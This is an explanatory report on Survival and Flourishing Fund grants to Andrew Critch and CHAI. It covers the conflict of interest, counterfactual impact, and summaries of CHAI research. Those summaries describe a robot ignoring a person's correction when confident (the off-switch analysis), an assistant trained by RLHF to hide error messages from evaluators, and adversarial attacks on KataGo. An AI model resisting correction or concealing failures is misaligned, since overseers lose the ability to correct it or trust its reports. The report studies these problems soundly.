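Critch and Russell acknowledge that a classification can cover every case without being useful. An example would be sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. Their questions are more useful because different answers call for different remedies, but the questions can be hard to answer. For example, the difference between "worse than expected" and "willful indifference" depends on what the creators knew. In their story about indifference, an outside audit clears the company because nobody can interpret its system.

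*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the classification also doesn't consider how many people help cause a catastrophe and doesn't explicitly consider the killing of all humanity, although the production web story can end in human extinction.

### How much of this the grant paid for

None of the three works lists SFF, Tallinn or BERI as a funder. Critch and Krueger thank Tallinn in their agenda, but only for editorial feedback, and it came out a year before the expected payment. The 2022 and 2023 papers have no acknowledgements. The first appeared about 14 months after June 2021 and the second about two years after. Both give CHAI as Critch's affiliation, so the grant very likely supported some of his time on them.

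The ideas predate the grant, however. Critch had published the key theorem in 2019, and the 2022 paper mentions reviewers' comments on earlier drafts. The 2020 agenda already sorted extinction risks first by whether any single team was responsible, and then by whether that team had failed to recognize the system's power or the danger it posed. The 2023 classification extends that scheme to other kinds of harm. The grant is therefore better described as support for an existing line of research than as the start of a new one.

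Critch wrote on the AI Alignment Forum that many ideas in the 2023 paper would be familiar to readers there. He hoped it would persuade a wider audience that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to identify risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled from existing classifications, includes the 2023 paper among its sources, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites the paper on open-source games. These citations are evidence that other researchers in the field know the papers, but weak evidence that they accept the arguments.

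Critch is now chief executive of HealthcareAgents, a company he co-founded that advocates early access to AI-enhanced health care for patients. He still has a part-time appointment at CHAI and volunteers as president of BERI.

### The conflict of interest

Critch's roles would create a conflict even if everyone acted properly. Evaluators may find it awkward to give a low score to the person who set up the fund. An applicant who helped design the S-Process also knows better than other applicants how it turns scores into grants.

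The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) named Critch as one of six Recommenders in its round at the end of 2019. For the round that produced his grant, SFF named Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace, Oliver Habryka and Adam Marblestone, while two others stayed anonymous. It is therefore unclear from the list whether Critch took part, but nothing in SFF's announcement suggests that he did, and he had agreed to be named in 2019.

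SFF's rules for its next round would have barred a Recommender with a conflict of interest from directing money to Critch. Those rules don't appear in SFF's announcement of the early 2021 results, so the rules may have been different when Critch applied. By comparison, Open Philanthropy publishes a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, with a section on investigating and recommending grants.

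Rules like these matter more in the S-Process than in a committee that decides by majority, because one enthusiastic Recommender can be enough to secure a grant. They also handle formal ties better than friendship or professional respect. Habryka, for example, had served alongside Critch in 2019. That is normal in a small field, and a rule that excluded every such acquaintance might leave few qualified evaluators. SFF also let Recommenders and Funders talk outside the process as much as they liked, so a rule that applied only to its meetings could not cover every conversation.

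The early 2021 round had another safeguard, which was that any one of the six Recommenders could have kept Critch's grant off the public list. None did, but this is only modest evidence in the grant's favor, because vetoing a grant to the fund's founder would have been uncomfortable and would have removed only the group's endorsement. Recommenders were also free to publish their own scores. Giving the money to the UC Berkeley Foundation helped too, because it kept the money out of BERI, which Critch had co-founded, and placed it under the university's spending rules.

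The strongest defense is that the money was Tallinn's. He had supported Critch in establishing SFF and had commented on the 2020 agenda, so he knew both Critch and the research. Tallinn could also have funded Critch without SFF's endorsement, and donors often support people whose work they already know. The $1 million for Krueger's group makes the size of Critch's grant look less unusual, although a group would normally need more money than one researcher.

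The conflict of interest still matters to other applicants, who competed for the same money, and to outsiders, who may treat an SFF recommendation as an independent judgment of quality, even though Tallinn was free to choose whom to fund. The grant is better evidence of Tallinn's confidence in Critch than of how Critch's work compared with a stranger's. SFF could have made the grant more informative by explaining, when it published the result, how it had handled the conflict.

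CHAI now helps evaluate other applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) lists it among nine organizations that advise Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that helps carry out SFF's grants. The company asked panel members for nonbinding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, mainly to help identify any that might do more harm than good. It usually tells Recommenders how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and the Funders can see what each organization wrote. The company's description of the panel doesn't cover what happens when a member has a stake in a proposed grant.

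## What the center's other SFF money supported

Apart from Critch's grant, SFF lists $779,000 for CHAI as a whole in 2020 and $1,297,000 for the BERI-CHAI collaboration between 2021 and 2023. CHAI announced the 2020 gift as $799,000, which is $20,000 more than SFF lists. It didn't mention any particular use for the money, which makes it much harder to trace than Critch's grant.

### Why a paper from a grant year is not a result of the grant

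In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) says CHAI's income in 2020 came mainly from gifts by organizations and individuals. General gifts go into a common budget, so no one can trace a particular student's funding to a particular donor. By either figure, the 2020 gift equals a little over a quarter of what CHAI spent in 2020 and 2021 combined. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) counts 54 papers by CHAI researchers from July 2020 to December 2021, and the same share of those would be about 15.

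That number is a poor measure of the grant's effect, which is the difference between what CHAI did and what it would have done without the money. CHAI had such a large balance by the end of 2021 that part of the grant may only have added to its reserves. The grant would have covered about five months of the spending CHAI then expected.

A paper's acknowledgements are better evidence, though still incomplete. Authors usually name the grants that paid their salaries or fellowships, but may leave out a donor who paid for a shared computer or a workshop where the idea came up.

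BERI sent an anonymous survey to 58 people at its 14 university collaborations and received 28 replies in January 2022. On average, respondents estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or with more work for the researchers. They thought BERI had made about 1% of projects slower or more difficult.

These figures cover all of BERI's partners, not just CHAI, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. The averages also count each respondent equally, however many projects they had. But even these mostly friendly respondents thought BERI saved them time more often than it made a project possible, and the same is probably true of much of the money that went to CHAI through BERI.

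### Engineers, interns, computers and workshops

Other donors to the same work specified what their money was for, and SFF's grants to the collaboration probably paid for similar things. Open Philanthropy paid for interns, computing and research engineers. Professors and students had persuaded it that CHAI could make more progress with engineering help. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists another $48,000 to CHAI for research engineers.

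Steven Wang and Cody Wild, two of CHAI's research engineers in this period, both worked on a 2021 study of how machines learn by imitating demonstrations. Wild was also an author of an earlier CHAI paper on attacking simulated robots. By the end of 2021, Wang was leaving for a master's degree at ETH Zurich and Wild for Google Research. Russell doesn't say who paid them, so their work can't be credited to SFF's donors.

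Most of CHAI's people were students. In September 2020 it had about 25 doctoral students, nine faculty investigators and a staff of five. In the eighteen months covered by its next report, six students finished their doctorates and eight new graduate students joined. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists four more completed doctorates and 32 papers by student researchers between May 2022 and April 2023.

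Adam Gleave, who helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, argued in 2021 that this training was valuable in itself. He estimated that students from a safety-focused lab save six months to a year that they would otherwise spend reading the literature and clarifying their ideas. He also called CHAI the only academic lab with a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety. Gleave was a doctoral student at CHAI, so he knew the lab well but was not a neutral judge of it.

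CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it moved online. The 2021 workshop, also online, had 26 talks and participants from more than 100 institutions, and more than 200 people attended the June 2023 workshop at Asilomar, California. Slightly over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to change their work significantly, but CHAI invites people recommended by past participants, so this was a receptive audience. CHAI also held a workshop for 51 people in October 2022, but the US National Science Foundation funded that one.

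### Assistance games

General support for CHAI was meant to advance research that starts from a criticism of how people usually build AI. Designers normally give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine pursues it even if they left out something important. Russell instead proposes three principles. The machine's only aim should be to help people get the future they prefer, it should be uncertain about what they prefer, and it should treat their behavior as evidence of those preferences.

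An assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. A person and a robot act in the same environment, and both receive the same reward after each step. The reward depends on a quantity, usually written θ, that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts only with probabilities for its possible values. A solution is a strategy for each player that together maximize their total expected reward. Because the robot gets more reward when it knows θ, it has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept corrections.

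The same logic can give a robot a reason to let a person switch it off. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. If it first lets the person decide, and the person knows which value is correct, the person approves the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

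The robot gains from asking because the person has information it lacks, so this argument doesn't require the robot to value obedience. If the person always chooses correctly, asking never has a lower expected value than acting at once, since the person removes only the bad outcomes. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell developed this argument in a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*.

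### When the person errs or the robot is sure

The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes, and also if the robot becomes confident. The table extends the example to cover both.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a person who is always right | Ask a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

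If the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and the person errs with probability *e*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and asking is worth 10(*p* − *e*). Asking is better only when *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*, the robot's probability that the action is bad. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good does better, by its own calculation, to ignore a person who errs 10% of the time.

This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. A self-driving car shouldn't let a confused passenger steer into a wall. Another CHAI paper from 2017, *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, showed that robots perform best when they are neither completely obedient nor completely stubborn. But Russell warned that because some disobedience makes a machine more useful, companies seeking efficiency will tend to build systems that sometimes ignore their users.

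Unjustified confidence is much more dangerous. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that a harmful action is good, and the person errs only 5% of the time. The robot values acting at 9.8 and asking at 9.4, so it acts and does 10 units of harm, although the person would very probably have stopped it. Russell acknowledged that a machine can still resist being switched off if it wrongly believes it knows people's preferences perfectly, and he called the 2017 result a partial solution.

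CHAI's main response is to design machines that stay uncertain about the right things. In its work on inverse reward design, the robot treats the objective its designers wrote down as imperfect evidence of what they wanted, reliable mainly in the situations they had in mind. In situations they didn't foresee, the robot becomes uncertain again and acts cautiously, which is meant to protect people. This doesn't help if the robot's starting assumptions rule out what the designers really wanted, because no amount of evidence will then lead it to consider that possibility.

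### Judging work from an incomplete view

People can also mislead a machine when they see only part of what it did. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare a system's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, examined what RLHF teaches a system when evaluators can't see everything.

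In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no errors doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failed installation or left the system untouched. If the user takes a clean log as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors, even though nobody intended this.

Lang and colleagues proved that this is part of a general pattern. Their proof assumes that each situation always looks the same to the evaluator, and that training has unlimited comparisons to learn from. Training then produces the system whose work looks best. The main steps are short:

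1. Compare the trained system with the best possible one. The trained system's work looks at least as good, because training selects for looks.
2. Suppose its work is actually worse. Then the difference between how good the work looks and how good it is must be larger for the trained system than for the best one.
3. That difference equals the average amount by which people overrate the work, minus the average amount by which they underrate it. It can grow only if people overrate the work more or underrate it less.

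Lang and colleagues call the first possibility deceptive inflation. Hiding error messages is an example. They call the second overjustification, in which the system gives up some real value to make a better impression. Suppose the best assistant does work worth 10, but its short logs make the work look worth only 7. Another assistant puts effort into long, reassuring logs, and its work is worth 9 and looks worth 9. Training would produce the second assistant because its work looks better.

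One objection is that evaluators would learn to distrust clean logs. The mathematics partly supports this, since evaluators who knew exactly how a system behaves would give correct feedback on average even if they saw nothing. But Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic, and evaluators who had it would have little need to watch the system.

Lang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the training method includes a model of what the evaluator sees and believes, and it improved performance in small experiments. With such a model, the feedback sometimes contains enough information to recover what the person wants. In other cases, very different goals would produce identical feedback, so more comparisons wouldn't help. They cite two other 2024 studies that give the theory some practical support, since both found deceptive behavior after training with evaluators who had limited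 information or time.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

CHAI also looked for hidden weaknesses in systems that already seemed reliable. In 2020, Gleave, Wild, Russell and others showed that an opponent could defeat simulated robots by behaving strangely instead of playing well. It was unclear whether the same approach would work against a system much better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested it on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

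KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained an attacking program in games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network for its response to a position but had no access to the network's internal settings.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked this rather technical way to win by forbidding KataGo to pass while that could still affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

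They trained a second attacker against the protected program, and this one exploited a real failure in KataGo's Go judgment. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 possible continuations per move, a setting at which KataGo is stronger than any human player. With 10 million per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs can beat the attacker, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo without becoming good at Go.

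Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Playing online without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program. Other people later used the method against several other leading Go programs, which shared the weakness.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched only lightly. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version when KataGo searched 4,096 continuations per move. Because the defense increased the computation needed for the attack, they thought much more defensive training might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit.

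Russell presented the study as CHAI research, which is fair but incomplete. Five of the eleven authors had Berkeley affiliations, and several worked at FAR AI, a safety research organization that Gleave joined after his doctorate. Russell himself contributed guidance and general feedback. The only funding mentioned in the acknowledgements is support for the lead author, Tony Wang, from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center at the Broad Institute.

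### Assistance games in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, in which the robot had fewer than 20 possible goals to choose between. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in an environment based on Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

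PPO, a standard learning method, failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. It helped slightly more when Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded it only for its own blocks, but they warned that this could be dangerous because an assistant might stop the person from working in order to earn the points itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network uses the game so far to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The program then uses these predictions to try out possible sequences of moves and choose a promising one. The predictions improve as the person builds. The method adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, where the rules and the goal are known from the start.

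The assistant also needed to practice with a simulated partner that made errors as real people do. Simulated people who built almost perfectly were unrealistic, finishing at least 79% of a house in three minutes when real people finished 25%. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recorded five people building houses and created a simulated person that combined imitation of their moves with some planning. It finished 26% in three minutes.

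They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on common ways of training AI. One predicts what the person will do next and does it when confident, much like software that completes a programmer's code. The other also learns to imitate an expert human helper. The table shows each assistant's average results with the simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share built by the assistant |
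|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house alone and with different helpers, in random order after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones.

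This is strong evidence that assistance games can work with far more goals than researchers had managed before. It's weaker evidence that they improve on today's chatbot training, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game. They propose treating a conversation as an assistance game, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the user's task was done. This training would give a chatbot an incentive to ask questions and less incentive to deceive the user, because the judge would be given the real task. But the chatbot could still learn the wrong behavior if the model of people is wrong or the judge makes mistakes.

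The acknowledgements credit an Open Philanthropy grant to CHAI, a National Science Foundation grant to Dragan, and fellowships for two of the authors. They don't mention SFF, Tallinn or BERI. One author, Justin Svegliato, had joined CHAI as a postdoctoral researcher by the end of 2021, when the center had SFF's general grant, but there is no evidence that the grant paid his salary. If SFF's donors contributed to the Minecraft work, they did so indirectly, for example by helping pay for staff or equipment shared across the center.
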